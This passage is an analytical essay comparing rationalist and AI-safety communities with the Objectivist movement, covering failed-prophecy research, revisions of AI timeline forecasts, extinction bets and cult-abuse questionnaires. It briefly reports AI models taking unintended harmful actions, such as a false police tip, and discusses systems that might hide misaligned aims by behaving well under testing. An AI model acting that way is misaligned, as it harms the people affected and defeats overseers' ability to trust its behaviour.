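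Peikoff had a point about the name. Someone who adds a chapter to Kant's work shouldn't attribute it to Kant, and anybody can publish a revised Objectivism under another title. But the rule also determined who could stay in the movement. Kelley had to leave, founded a separate organisation, and set out his case in a 1990 book on "truth and toleration", reissued in 2000 as *The Contested Legacy of Ayn Rand*. Caplan, who attended the official summer seminar in the year of what he calls the "purge" of Kelley, says everything Heller wrote about the 1960s fits what he saw there.

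Kelley's organisation, now the Atlas Society, shows that Objectivists can be more tolerant. *Goddess, Undeified* (2010), the Atlas Society's review of Burns's biography, calls the book "engaging", while the Ayn Rand Institute says the book isn't worth reading.

### Three explanations

Shermer, the editor of *Skeptic* magazine, admires Rand and accepts most of her philosophy, but he blames its claim to certainty for the movement's cultish behavior. He argues that if reason can establish final moral truths, anyone who disagrees must have reasoned badly. The group can try to correct that person's reasoning, and if that fails, expulsion is the logical next step. Shermer also lists nine marks of a cult, including veneration of the leader, hidden agendas, and exploitation for money or sex. He finds them all in Rand's circle, though he admits that "exploitation" may be too strong a word for her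 affair with Branden.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Guardians of Ayn Rand*, disputes Shermer's explanation because chemists are almost completely certain of atomic theory and have not become a cult. He says that what happened to Rand was ordinary. Her admirers kept finding nicer things to say about her, and each compliment made the next seem more reasonable, which he calls a "happy death spiral". Rand enjoyed the praise too much to stop it. After the 1968 break, the moderates left and the most devoted stayed, which he calls "evaporative cooling". As in Iannaccone's strict churches, such departures raise the average devotion even if nobody who stays becomes more devoted.

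*Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult*, which Yudkowsky published the same month, extends the idea to any group with an unusual goal, good or bad. He argues that such groups drift towards cultishness unless their members work constantly against it, just as a house in a hot climate warms up when the air conditioning stops. In his view, calling the group's ideal "rationality" does not stop the drift. He also thinks people should ask how cultish a group is, and where, instead of whether it is a cult. Even science, he says, needs protection, such as journals that hide authors' names from reviewers so that fame counts for less.

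This is good advice but hard to test. If a group stays healthy, one can say its members resisted the drift, and if it goes bad, that they didn't try hard enough. A test would have to measure their efforts before the outcome was known. One commenter also objected that a group which publicly commits itself to reason is at least open to criticism it can't simply dismiss. Another replied that the group can redefine "rationality" to exclude the critic's methods. Rand's circle did roughly that when it treated a dislike of Rand's favourite composer as evidence of a defective mind.

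Caplan's explanation is the most worrying for rationalists. Catholics can openly say they accept something because the Pope teaches it, but Objectivists had to submit to Rand and also pretend that her arguments had persuaded them. The doctrine of independence therefore made the group more dishonest than an openly authoritarian one. Yudkowsky similarly says that telling followers to justify their beliefs by reason only teaches them to invent justifications for whatever the leader believes. A rationalist who agrees with Yudkowsky about almost everything may have followed the arguments or may be deferring to him, and may not know which.

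### The two movements compared

| | Objectivists in the 1960s | The rationalist mainstream | Likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canon | *Atlas Shrugged*, which one leader told Rothbard he had read thirty-five times. Leaders discouraged opponents' books | The Sequences. Their Berkeley reading group scheduled its 89th meeting for July 2026. The essays send readers to other people's science | Strong on having a canon, weak on outside reading |
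| Founder's authority | Rand's verdicts covered music, friends and marriages | Yudkowsky shapes opinions about AI but seldom directs anyone's life | Partial |
| Handling of dissent | Rand denounced questioners in public | People criticise Yudkowsky on the site he founded. The ban on discussing Roko's Basilisk was an exception | Weak |
| Expulsion | Trials, and instructions to shun | Organisers have excluded a few people, such as LaSota. Some critics of effective altruism say they lost friends, but no leader ordered it | Weak |
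| Therapy | Insiders treated members and denounced them | Leverage combined therapy with management. The mainstream has no such system | Strong only at Leverage |
| Money | Followers paid for lectures and therapy | The essays are free, and a few large funders pay many people's salaries | Weak, because the money flows the other way |
| Revision of doctrine | Only Rand could change it, and Peikoff later declared it closed | Yudkowsky tells readers to go beyond him, and many AI researchers reject his conclusions | Weak |

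Objectivism is a poor guide to how much a dissenting rationalist has to lose. Henderson lost some acquaintances and perhaps a few dollars when Peikoff condemned him, whereas an AI safety researcher who offends a major funder can lose a salary. However, no funder has Rand's power over what people read or whom they marry.

The two founders also differ more in how they treat followers and potential successors than in how they see themselves. In a 2022 essay listing reasons why advanced AI would probably kill everyone, Yudkowsky wrote that he was still the only person who could have written such a list. At least one effective altruist thought this looked cult-like. But Yudkowsky added that he had tried very hard to find a replacement and considered his failure a disaster. Brennan notes that Yudkowsky also discourages his readers from isolating themselves. Rand, by contrast, chose Branden as her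 "intellectual heir" and then destroyed his standing in the movement.

Readers have also felt free to tell Yudkowsky he was wrong about Rand, whereas in Rand's own circle disputing her view on that subject could have ended a friendship. His *Guardians of Ayn Rand* is part of the rationalist canon, but in 2012 a LessWrong user posted *In Defense of Ayn Rand* to dispute its portrait of her. The post received very little approval, with a score of 1.

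### What one precedent can show

Objectivism is enough to show that a group devoted to reason can become a cult, or something close to one. One case can't show how often such groups go wrong, and Shermer picked this one because the outcome was so surprising. Caplan mentions a group of economists at George Mason University who had met for lunch for thirteen years without expelling anybody. A lunch group is much easier to keep healthy than a movement with a philosophy of life, but people would also cite this one as a precedent if it had held show trials.

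Rationalists resemble the Objectivists in having a canon and admiring one writer. But Rand's circle became dangerous mainly through shunning, therapy by insiders, and the treatment of Rand's personal tastes as moral facts, all of which are rare or absent in the rationalist mainstream. The Objectivist case therefore doesn't show that rationalists must develop the same way.

Knowing about the precedent also gives little protection against repeating it. Yudkowsky's essays had been online for years before Leverage, Black Lotus and the Zizians formed, and LaSota was a keen reader of the site that hosts them.

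## How the communities respond when predictions fail

Objectivism didn't depend on anything happening by a particular date, but many people who expect AI to transform or destroy the world publish dates, so outsiders can see how they respond when they are wrong. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) predicts that they will become more devoted and recruit harder. The book's evidence is poor, and its theory covers predicted events that don't happen, whereas the best-known AI forecasts have mostly been wrong because AI advanced sooner than they predicted.

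### The flood that did not come

Leon Festinger, from whom Hassan took part of the BITE model, wrote *When Prophecy Fails* with Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They studied the followers of Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that beings from other planets guided her hand as she wrote. According to the messages, a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and flying saucers would rescue the believers first. The researchers and their paid observers joined the group by pretending to believe.

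Festinger and his colleagues theorized that when an event shows a group's prediction to have been wrong (a disconfirmation), believers experience what Festinger called cognitive dissonance, an uncomfortable conflict between their belief and what they can see. Someone who has given up a career for the belief can't easily drop it, but can ease the discomfort by persuading others, because a belief seems more likely to be true when more people share it. The researchers expected believers to recruit harder only if five conditions held.

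| Condition | Martin's followers | People who expect an AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| They hold the belief deeply and act on it | True of the core members | True of many who work on AI safety |
| They have taken steps that are hard to undo | Some lost jobs or gave away possessions | Some have changed career or moved, though many could go back |
| Events could clearly refute the belief | A flood on a named day | True of many forecasts about what AI will be able to do, but seldom of forecasts of extinction |
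| Events do refute it, and they recognise this | No flood and no saucers | True of some forecasts about AI's abilities, not of catastrophe |
| Other believers support them | They waited together at Martin's house | True, especially in Berkeley |

In the book's account, the group mostly avoided publicity before the date. On the night of 20 December, members removed all the metal from their clothes, including zips, and waited for a visitor at midnight, but nobody came. At 4.45 in the morning Martin wrote down a new message that God had called off the flood because the little group had spread so much light. That afternoon the group began telephoning newspapers. On Christmas Eve they sang carols in front of about 200 rowdy spectators while they waited for another saucer.

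### The case against the book

In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) used newly unsealed notes from Festinger's papers to argue that the book's central claims are false and that the researchers knew it. The group had been recruiting for months before the predicted date. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's two most important followers, published her warnings in a magazine in September and October 1954 and announced a book. He also told some visiting teenagers before the date that only 144,000 people would be saved, adding "that's pretty select, isn't it?"

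The book also treats similar events differently depending on when they happened. In early December a man came to sell Martin cemetery plots, and she and a friend spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to him. On 18 December she lectured an air force sergeant for an hour and a half. The book counts the talk with the salesman as part of a period of little recruitment and the lecture to the sergeant as evidence of how hard the group was trying to recruit.

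Worse, the researchers helped to produce the behaviour they were studying. Martin believed that Riecken, whom she called Brother Henry, had a high spiritual rank. After the saucers failed to arrive, Riecken mocked her first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Laughead followed, and Riecken asked for help with his doubts. Laughead replied with a speech about faith, in which he said "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts had gone. According to Festinger's notes, Martin brightened up and started writing the message about the light.

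Kelly is less convincing about what happened next. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected saucers to pick her up physically, and Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted. Kelly calls this recanting, but it looks at least as much like rationalisation, since both of them replaced a failed prediction with one that nobody could check. *Prophecy and Dissonance* (2009) argues that scholars had wrongly reduced the theory to whether believers recruit, and Martin's remark is an example of what that test misses. But the group dissolved, and Kelly found no defence of the prophecy in 24 later volumes of Martin's teachings, so the failure was far from making these believers stronger.

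Later groups have reacted in different ways. Kelly cites studies of American Pentecostals who did not recruit harder after a failed apocalypse, and of Jehovah's Witnesses who recruited less. *What Really Happens When Prophecy Fails* reports that Lubavitch, a Hasidic Jewish movement, kept up its missionary work at the same high level after the death of its leader, whom many took for the Messiah. *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy* (Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues, 1997) follows a Baha'i sect whose members entered fallout shelters on 29 April 1980, expecting a third of humanity to die within an hour. An earlier study had found that the group lost members and enthusiasm after the prediction failed, but the sect was still making predictions years later.

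In an influential 1999 review, the sociologist Lorne Dawson concluded that Festinger had overemphasised recruitment but was right that many groups survive failed prophecies. In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, Kelly (2023) disputes the claim about survival too, because one of the groups Dawson counted as surviving had already ceased to exist, according to Dawson's own source. Kelly argues that researchers mostly study groups that lasted long enough to be noticed, and that even among the published cases the most common outcome is that the group ends. Groups that base a prophecy on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, do better than those relying on one person's revelations.

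Given this research, critics in the argument about AI can't assume that people who keep campaigning after a missed date are behaving like a cult, since cults often fall apart instead. An abandoned forecast doesn't prove that a group is healthy either, because Martin's followers abandoned theirs. It's more useful to look at what people committed themselves to beforehand, how they explain a miss, and whether they change anything besides the date.

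### Forecasts of AI progress

Around 2000, Yudkowsky hoped to see AI overtake human intelligence within a decade or so, and it didn't. In his better-documented mistakes, he underestimated AI. In a comment on a post by Caplan (2017), he said he had lost a multi-thousand-dollar bet that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, would not beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

The most closely watched forecast was *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which came from Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project in April 2025. It told a month-by-month story in which AI takes over programming and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. In November the authors added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year, while their medians (the dates by which they gave the event a 50% chance of having happened) were somewhat later. These statements are consistent, since a distribution with a long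 tail of late dates has a median later than its peak. But given the title, most readers would take 2027 to be the prediction, so the authors share the blame for the misunderstanding.

The team's dates moved later. By about the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" was late 2029. This is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the speed in the scenario. Averaging the individual predictions gave a more flattering 75 per cent, but they thought this was a worse indicator and reported it second. In July they added that newer data suggested about 75 per cent.

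Their dates had already begun to move earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put Kokotajlo's forecast for an automated coder at mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their old method had "huge weaknesses", and they replaced it with one based on how much AI speeds up programmers. The change made little difference to the dates. This matters because a forecaster can hide a rationalisation by choosing whichever method gives the preferred answer.

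The large change came on 10 November. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as before, which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of such a speed-up by then had been less than 4 per cent. They all now expect an AI that can replace a company's best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously put the chance of such an AI arriving before 2029 at only 50 per cent.

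The forecasters have publicised their own errors, which a group protecting a prophecy would be unlikely to do. Earlier in the year they published a grade showing that the world was behind their scenario. The November post has a section on why their model was wrong, and it asks readers to report mistakes. Readers still have grounds for caution about the new forecast, because it relies heavily on one estimate about one company. The estimate is 2, and METR said it wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. The post also calls for an urgent pause in AI development, which gives the forecasters a reason to sound alarming, but they had the same reason when they published the grade.

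Others have also revised their forecasts in public. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that AI progress would be very fast in 2025, and that by August AI might complete eight-hour programming tasks half the time. That month, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reported that progress had been only somewhat faster than the historical rate. The length of task that AI could complete was doubling about every 135 days, compared with about 210 historically. LessWrong readers gave the post 170 points, so they evidently don't punish everyone who says that AI is progressing more slowly than some of them feared.

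Others had also underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts in October. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd found that his own forecasts had also been too slow.

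Todd belongs to a movement that has long said AI would matter enormously, so he has an interest in this result. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a milder result over a shorter period. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40 per cent, and the best system scored 40.7 per cent. The clearest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where forecasts were about 20 percentage points too low. Neither analysis supports the idea that hype led forecasters in general to overestimate AI progress.

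### Fast progress, misalignment and catastrophe

The argument that AI will kill everyone combines at least three claims: that AI will improve very quickly, that the resulting systems will pursue aims their makers did not intend, and that those systems will then cause a catastrophe. Any one of these claims could be false even if the others are true.

Predictions of fast AI progress have largely proved correct. The evidence for misalignment is real but more limited, and the predicted catastrophe hasn't happened. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its Claude models had taken unintended actions, including giving Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide and submitting incomplete visa applications on a government website. Such incidents show that developers don't fully control what their systems do, but not that a system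 has lasting aims of its own or that its behaviour will get worse as it becomes more capable.

Suppose someone in 2020 thought fast progress had a 50 per cent chance, misalignment a 50 per cent chance if progress was fast, and catastrophe a 20 per cent chance if both happened. Multiplying these gives a 5 per cent chance of all three. Once fast progress is certain, the product rises to 10 per cent. This person should worry more, but only because they no longer doubt that progress would be fast. Their 20 per cent estimate stays the same, because fast progress is not evidence about whether misaligned systems would kill people. Someone who always expected fast progress, and expected people to keep control, has no reason to change their mind.

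Scott Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, that an essay Kokotajlo published in 2021 could pass for a slightly garbled history of the following four years. That is impressive, even allowing for the fact that Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*. A forecaster who was right about AI's abilities has earned some trust on that subject, but nobody has a record of correctly predicting human extinction.

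A bet from August 2026 tests the prediction of fast economic change but not the fear of extinction, since a boom that harmed nobody would count as a win. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), William MacAskill and two others stake $60,000 against $240,000 that inflation-adjusted American output per person will grow by at least 15 per cent within a single year by the end of 2033. They would break even on average if the chance of that were 20 per cent.

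### Why extinction is hard to disconfirm

If the world survives 2030, someone who expects AI to cause extinction can still predict it for 2035, because surviving one date doesn't rule out a later one. Nobody would be left to record a correct prophecy of extinction, so anyone who checks such a prophecy will find it false, however well-founded the warning was. The long list of failed doomsdays is therefore a weaker argument against the AI prediction than it seems, although it's a good reason to ask what makes this prediction different.

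Survival can still count as evidence if the view implies a risk in every year. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AI carries a 10 per cent annual risk of extinction, and a 50 per cent chance that it carries none. The chance of surviving ten years of that risk is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. After ten safe years, the probability that the risk was real falls from 50 per cent to 0.35 / (0.35 + 1), or about 26 per cent. But Yudkowsky's main claim is that everyone will die soon after somebody builds AI much smarter than people, unless researchers first learn to align it. Surviving the years before anyone builds such a system doesn't test that claim.

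Caplan found a way to bet on extinction by having the optimist pay first. In January 2017 he sent Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth".

The bet is weaker evidence of Yudkowsky's beliefs than people tend to assume. One commenter pointed out that it works like a loan, and Caplan described it mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5 per cent. If Yudkowsky could borrow elsewhere at a real rate *r*, he breaks even when the probability of extinction *p* satisfies 100 = (1 − *p*) × 200 / (1 + *r*)¹³. That makes *p* about 35 per cent at 2 per cent interest, about 17 per cent at 4 per cent, and roughly zero at 5.5 per cent. Yudkowsky also said that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong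 epistemic stance". He had noticed that Caplan always won his bets, and joked that he wanted to use this talent to save the world. If humanity is still here in 2030, he will have lost the bet, but it would be unfair to say that he had firmly predicted extinction by then.

A less famous bet fits Yudkowsky's views better. A commenter under Caplan's post said he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and would get $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody creates unaligned superintelligent AI and the world is not destroyed. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky would expect to profit only if he thought the chance of that outcome was below 1 per cent. The bet directly tests the link between misalignment and catastrophe, and it has no deadline that could be postponed.

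Few people have made similar bets. Caplan remarked in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that Yudkowsky had "legions of disciples" but that only one other person, Greg Colburn, had accepted the same terms, for $250 against $500. In another bet, which falls due sooner, an effective altruist who thinks extinction very unlikely gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group. He or she will get back €20,000 plus inflation if the pessimist who took the bet, or his heirs, are alive at the end of 2027. The shortage of takers might mean that believers are less sure than they sound, or equally that people who fear extinction don't think borrowing small sums is worth their time.

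As the message about the light shows, believers can also respond to a failed prophecy by taking credit for the world's survival. Scholars use the term "avertive" for beliefs in a catastrophe that people can prevent, and *Avertive Apocalypticism* (2013) finds the pattern in secular movements such as environmentalism as well as in religions. AI safety fits this description too. Claims to have prevented a disaster are sometimes true, as when engineers repair a failing dam, but Martin had no way to show that her group's light had affected the weather. AI safety researchers who want the credit would have to name the dangerous behaviour in advance, then show that it appears without their work and disappears with it.

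### What would count against the view

Some observations would still count against it. The replies in the table are hypothetical.

| Observation | What it counts against | Revision | Rationalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's abilities stall for years while investment keeps growing | Fast progress | Publish later dates and say which assumption was wrong | Claim that the companies are hiding their real systems |
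| Far more capable systems behave as intended, even when they seem to have a chance to get away with something else | Misalignment | Lower the estimated risk and move money to other problems | Treat good behaviour as a sign of cleverer deception |
| People lose control of powerful systems several times and recover each time | The idea that humanity gets only one chance | Accept that some mistakes are survivable | Call every recovery luck |
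| Unaligned AI much smarter than people runs most of the economy for years, and people are still alive | Catastrophe | Say publicly that the forecast of near-certain death was wrong | Say that it wasn't real superintelligence, or that the killing will start later |

The reply about deception is the hardest to judge, because a system that was hiding its aims would behave well. Yudkowsky gave the right test in a 2007 essay in the Sequences. If bad behaviour would make you more confident in a theory, good behaviour must make you less confident. Suppose someone puts the chance that a system is misaligned at 40 per cent and runs a test that is equally likely to go well or badly. If a bad result would raise the estimate to 60 per cent, a good one must lower it to 20. Someone whose estimate rises after either result is rationalising, though a good result on an easy test should lower the estimate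 only slightly.

On the prediction site Manifold, the market *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying* lets people bet on whether Yudkowsky would then admit that he was wrong. Manifold requires an unambiguous public statement within 24 months, and cancels the market if everybody has died. The market once stood at 34 per cent, but so few people had traded on it that the number means little.

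So far, the communities' public forecasters have responded well when their dates needed revising. They have moved them both earlier and later, given reasons, and graded their own predictions. But forecasters are the members who most enjoy checking their predictions, and ordinary members who have built a career on the danger may find it harder. The forecasters' revisions also all concern how fast AI improves. They have not yet faced the harder test of deciding whether to give up the belief that this progress will end in catastrophe.

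The AI Futures Project's latest forecast will be easy to check at the end of 2027. If no company has an AI that can replace its best researchers by then, the team could fairly cite its condition about a deliberate slowdown only if one has happened.

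## What scales and surveys can measure

It is harder to check how the communities treat their members than whether a forecast came true, because most of the evidence about treatment comes from people who chose to write about their experiences. Since the 1990s, psychologists have tried to measure abuse in groups by using questionnaires, which can also reach people who would never publish an essay.

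A validated scale is a questionnaire that researchers have tested and shown to give consistent scores and measure what they intend. Consistency is much easier to show. Twenty questions about robes, chanting and unusual diets would probably give consistent scores, but they would measure how odd a group looks rather than how it treats people.

### Scales built on former members

*The Group Psychological Abuse Scale* (Chambers, Langone and colleagues, 1994) is based on former members' ratings of 112 statements about their groups. It keeps 28 that fell fairly clearly into four clusters. *Development and validation of the Psychological Abuse Experienced in Groups Scale* (Saldaña, Rodríguez-Carballeira and colleagues, 2017) presents a newer questionnaire about what happened to the respondent personally. For his dissertation, Hassan turned the BITE model into 132 statements and put them online.

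| | Group Psychological Abuse Scale | Psychological Abuse Experienced in Groups Scale | Hassan's BITE survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 28, rated from 1 to 5 | 31, rated from 0 to 4 | 132, rated from 1 to 6 |
| Headings | Compliance, exploitation, mind control, anxious dependency | Isolation, control of information, control over personal life, emotional abuse, indoctrination, imposed authority | Behaviour, information, thought, emotion |
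| Something it asks about | Whether the group expects members to live together | Whether the group isolated the respondent | Whether the group saw critical questions as rebellious |
| Respondents | 308 former members of 101 groups | 138 former members of 66 groups | 1,044 people, 83% of them former members of a high-control group |
| Consistency (alpha) | .81 overall, .70 to .81 by heading | .94 overall, .67 to .83 by heading | .98 in one place, .93 in another |

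Alpha usually runs from 0 to 1, and is high when people who agree with one statement tend to agree with the others. It also rises with the number of statements. If *k* statements have an average correlation of *r* with one another, alpha is roughly *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With a weak average correlation of 0.1, seven statements give an alpha of 0.44, but 132 statements give 0.94. Hassan's very high figure is therefore less impressive than it looks.

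Some items in the 1994 scale would raise the scores of harmless groups. Three of the seven exploitation items are about whether raising money, recruiting members and gaining political power are major goals. A campaign for AI regulation could deserve a 5 on all three. Even with the lowest score on the other four, it would get 19 out of 35, not far below the 23 that the former members gave their groups on average. Other items require respondents to draw a conclusion instead of reporting a fact, such as whether the group uses "coercive persuasion and mind control". Saldaña and colleagues made both criticisms and wrote their own items about specific behaviour.

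They also used a revised version of the older scale, for which an earlier researcher had proposed a cut-off of 74 to separate former members of abusive groups from the general public. Someone who chose the middle answer for all 28 statements would score 84, so a respondent with no strong opinion about a group could still score in the abusive range.

The choice of respondents is a bigger problem. Most people in the 1994 study had contacted one of two organisations that warned the public about cults, and one of the researchers, Michael Langone, ran one of those organisations. Chambers and colleagues chose self-described victims because experts had no agreed way of diagnosing a cult and victims seemed the best people to describe the abuse. That was a sensible way to find out what to ask, but a scale tested only on people who say their group was abusive can't show how contented members of a demanding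 group would score.

In the 2017 study, two-thirds of the respondents came through organisations that educate people about abusive groups, and 77 per cent had sought psychological help over their experiences. Critics of such research have argued that these organisations teach former members to exaggerate. Saldaña and colleagues found no significant difference in scores between people who had contacted such organisations and people who hadn't. This is some evidence against the criticism, although everyone in the sample had already concluded that their group was abusive or too controlling.

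Surprisingly, people who reported more abuse were not more distressed when surveyed. Respondents had left their groups an average of twelve years earlier, so they may have recovered to different degrees for reasons unrelated to the abuse. Most also scored near the top of the scale, which makes a relationship harder to detect. People who had sought counselling after leaving did report more abuse, averaging 95 out of 124 against 79 for those who hadn't. The scale seems to measure how people remember being treated, and researchers would need separate questions to measure lasting harm.

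Researchers have also run some of the more demanding tests. Chambers and colleagues describe a master's thesis that gave the 1994 scale to former members of the Cincinnati Church of Christ, which many people called a cult, and of InterVarsity, a mainstream Christian student group. The former Church of Christ members scored much higher under all four headings. *Fiabilidad Test-Retest y Validez Diagnostica* (Almendros and colleagues, 2012) gave a Spanish version to 101 former members and studied whether people's scores stay stable when they answer twice. *Group Psychological Abuse Perpetration* (Saldaña, Antelo and Rodríguez-Carballeira, 2023) surveyed 1,480 former members of various groups, 534 of whom had not suffered abuse. Its newer scale covers abuse that members commit, so it would suit a place like Leverage Research, where members harmed one another.

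### What Hassan's survey tested

Hassan tested whether the statements give consistent scores and whether the four BITE headings measure four different things. The headings mostly do not. A single pattern, which he named "authoritarian control", accounted for 35 per cent of the variation in people's answers. *A New Framework* (Psychiatric Times, 2022), a summary by Hassan and two colleagues, dismisses the remaining 65 per cent as mainly noise.

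After the first pattern in Hassan's data, the next three accounted for about as much variation as nine, six and three average statements, respectively. Chambers and colleagues kept every pattern that accounted for more than three statements' worth, so by their rule Hassan had at least four patterns. He doesn't report which statements made up the three after the first, so readers can't tell whether they match his headings.

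A single dominant pattern also has two possible explanations. Groups that control one part of members' lives may tend to control the rest, or people who are angry with a group may mark it harshly on everything. Hassan's data can't distinguish between them. If the first explanation is right, the four headings are still a useful way to organise a list, but a group that does badly under all four hasn't failed four independent tests.

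About 11 per cent of Hassan's respondents said they were not former members of a high-control group, and the groups people could choose included the Boy Scouts. He could have made a better test by checking whether Scouts scored lower than former Scientologists, but he reports no such comparison. The dissertation's abstract presents alpha as evidence of validity, but a questionnaire can have a high alpha without measuring what it is meant to measure.

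He recruited respondents through his own websites and social media, and through online forums for former Mormons, Jehovah's Witnesses and Scientologists. He acknowledges that this may have attracted people who already knew his model. About 71 per cent of respondents had grown up in their group, most of them as Mormons or Jehovah's Witnesses. Their answers are a poor guide to adults who discover effective altruism at university.

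The behaviour heading supplied 31 of the 132 statements, but only six of the 51 that best fitted the main pattern. Four of those six concern obedience, questioning policy and relationships with outsiders. The other two concern hours spent in meetings and on recommended reading, which a doctoral student might also report.

### What makes people call a group a cult

Clearer Thinking, the organisation behind Spencer Greenberg's podcast, offers an online tool that asks people to rate a group of their choice from 0 to 4 on each of 15 traits. The traits include withholding information from newcomers, expecting large donations and discouraging contact with former members. Users also rate how much of a cult they think the group is, from 0 to 100 per cent. In *What makes something a cult?*, Travis M. reports the results from 1,528 people who completed the tool in about its first nine months. The main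 analysis covers only people who rated a group they belonged to or had left, and Travis M. doesn't say how many there were.

The 15 ratings together explained 63 per cent of the variation in how cultish these people thought their groups were. The best single predictor was discouraging members from seeking outside information. Unusual predictions about the future were the weakest predictor, with a correlation of 0.36, and alone explained about 13 per cent of the variation. Unusual practices were the second weakest, at 0.41. When Travis M. analysed all the traits together, pressure to conform was the strongest predictor, while unusual predictions and large demands on members' time were no longer statistically significant.

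These figures describe perception, because each person supplied both the ratings and the verdict. Suppose a happy member and a bitter former member rate the same group. The member gives it 0 for secrecy and calls it 5 per cent a cult, while the former member gives it 4 and calls it 90 per cent. Many such pairs would produce a strong correlation between secrecy and cultishness, even though the group's actual secrecy never varied. Travis M. acknowledges that people's verdicts may shape their trait ratings.

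Travis M. also treats the close match between the traits and people's verdicts as partial validation of the tool. The match shows that the tool measures what its users mean by "cult". Showing that it detects harm would require comparing the scores with evidence from outside the questionnaire, such as court findings or interviews with former members.

Greenberg is well known among effective altruists, and Travis M. does not discuss any ties between Clearer Thinking and the movement. If the organisation is friendly to effective altruists who make startling predictions, it might welcome a finding that such predictions matter little. But users chose which groups to rate, and they included religious, political and self-help groups, workplaces and families, so the result isn't mainly about effective altruism. It does suggest that people who call the AI safety community a cult are unlikely to be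 reacting only to its forecasts.

### What the communities ask their own members

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation within effective altruism, runs the movement's regular survey. Several of the survey's questions are relevant to the criteria for a cult, although it wasn't designed to detect one.

| Subject | What the survey asked | Result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends | In 2019, how many effective altruists people would feel comfortable asking for a favour | The most common answer was none, but 61% of the most engaged had more than ten | Whether they had friends outside the movement |
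| Mental health | In 2024, how the movement and its ideas had affected it | 37% better, 39% the same, 14% worse, 9% unsure | What caused the change |
| Satisfaction | In 2024, a rating of the community out of 10 | An average of 7.1 | What people who had left would say |
| Openness | In 2024, whether people would be comfortable bringing a friend to the movement's spaces | 70% were above the midpoint | Whether they tell the friend everything |
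| Leadership | In late 2023, whether the movement had a vacuum of leadership | 41% agreed and 22% disagreed | Who holds power informally |

The answer on leadership counts against the idea that effective altruists worship a leader, since people who revere somebody don't usually complain that nobody is in charge. The same survey also invited people to write down reasons for dissatisfaction. *Updates on community health survey results* reports that 20 per cent of those who did named leadership as a very important reason, in a category that included centralised power and a lack of accountability. Members can evidently feel both that the movement has too little leadership and that a few people have too much power.

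Some respondents also complained of groupthink and unwarranted deference. These unprompted complaints are useful, but nobody asked respondents directly whether they felt free to disagree. Researchers could learn more by asking what happened the last time they criticised a funder, a manager or a popular idea, and could count separately those who said they had never done so.

The most engaged members were more likely than less engaged people to say the movement had made their mental health worse (18 per cent against 9), but they were also more likely to say it had helped (40 per cent against 33). The question didn't separate the effects of the community from those of its ideas, so someone who lies awake worrying about extinction would give the same answer as someone whose manager bullies them.

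It's hard to know whether 14 per cent is high. In a discussion of *EA Survey 2022*, one of the people behind the survey said the right comparison group was unclear, because movements vary so much in who joins them. That is a reason to use several. Without a comparison group, a critic can call 14 per cent alarming and a defender can point to the 37 per cent who got better.

LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's current blog, also survey their readers and have asked about mental-health conditions. But many readers have never met another rationalist, so their answers reveal little about life in a group house or a small nonprofit. No published study seems to have given either abuse scale to a representative sample of rationalists, effective altruists or AI safety researchers. Any precise score for one of these communities therefore relies on personal judgment or on answers from volunteers.

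### The people a survey misses

Surveys of current members can badly underestimate harm, even if everyone answers honestly. Suppose 1,000 people join a community and it harms 200 of them. Over the following years, 90 per cent of the harmed people leave, compared with 40 per cent of the others. Only 20 harmed people remain, alongside 480 others.

A survey of former members has the opposite bias, and the bias gets much worse if researchers advertise in forums where unhappy people gather. The last row of the table shows the result if half of the former members who were harmed answer such an advertisement, but only a tenth of the others do.

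| Who answers | Harmed | Not harmed | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who joined | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Everyone who stayed | 20 | 480 | 4% |
| Everyone who left | 180 | 320 | 36% |
| Leavers who answer an advertisement | 90 | 32 | 74% |

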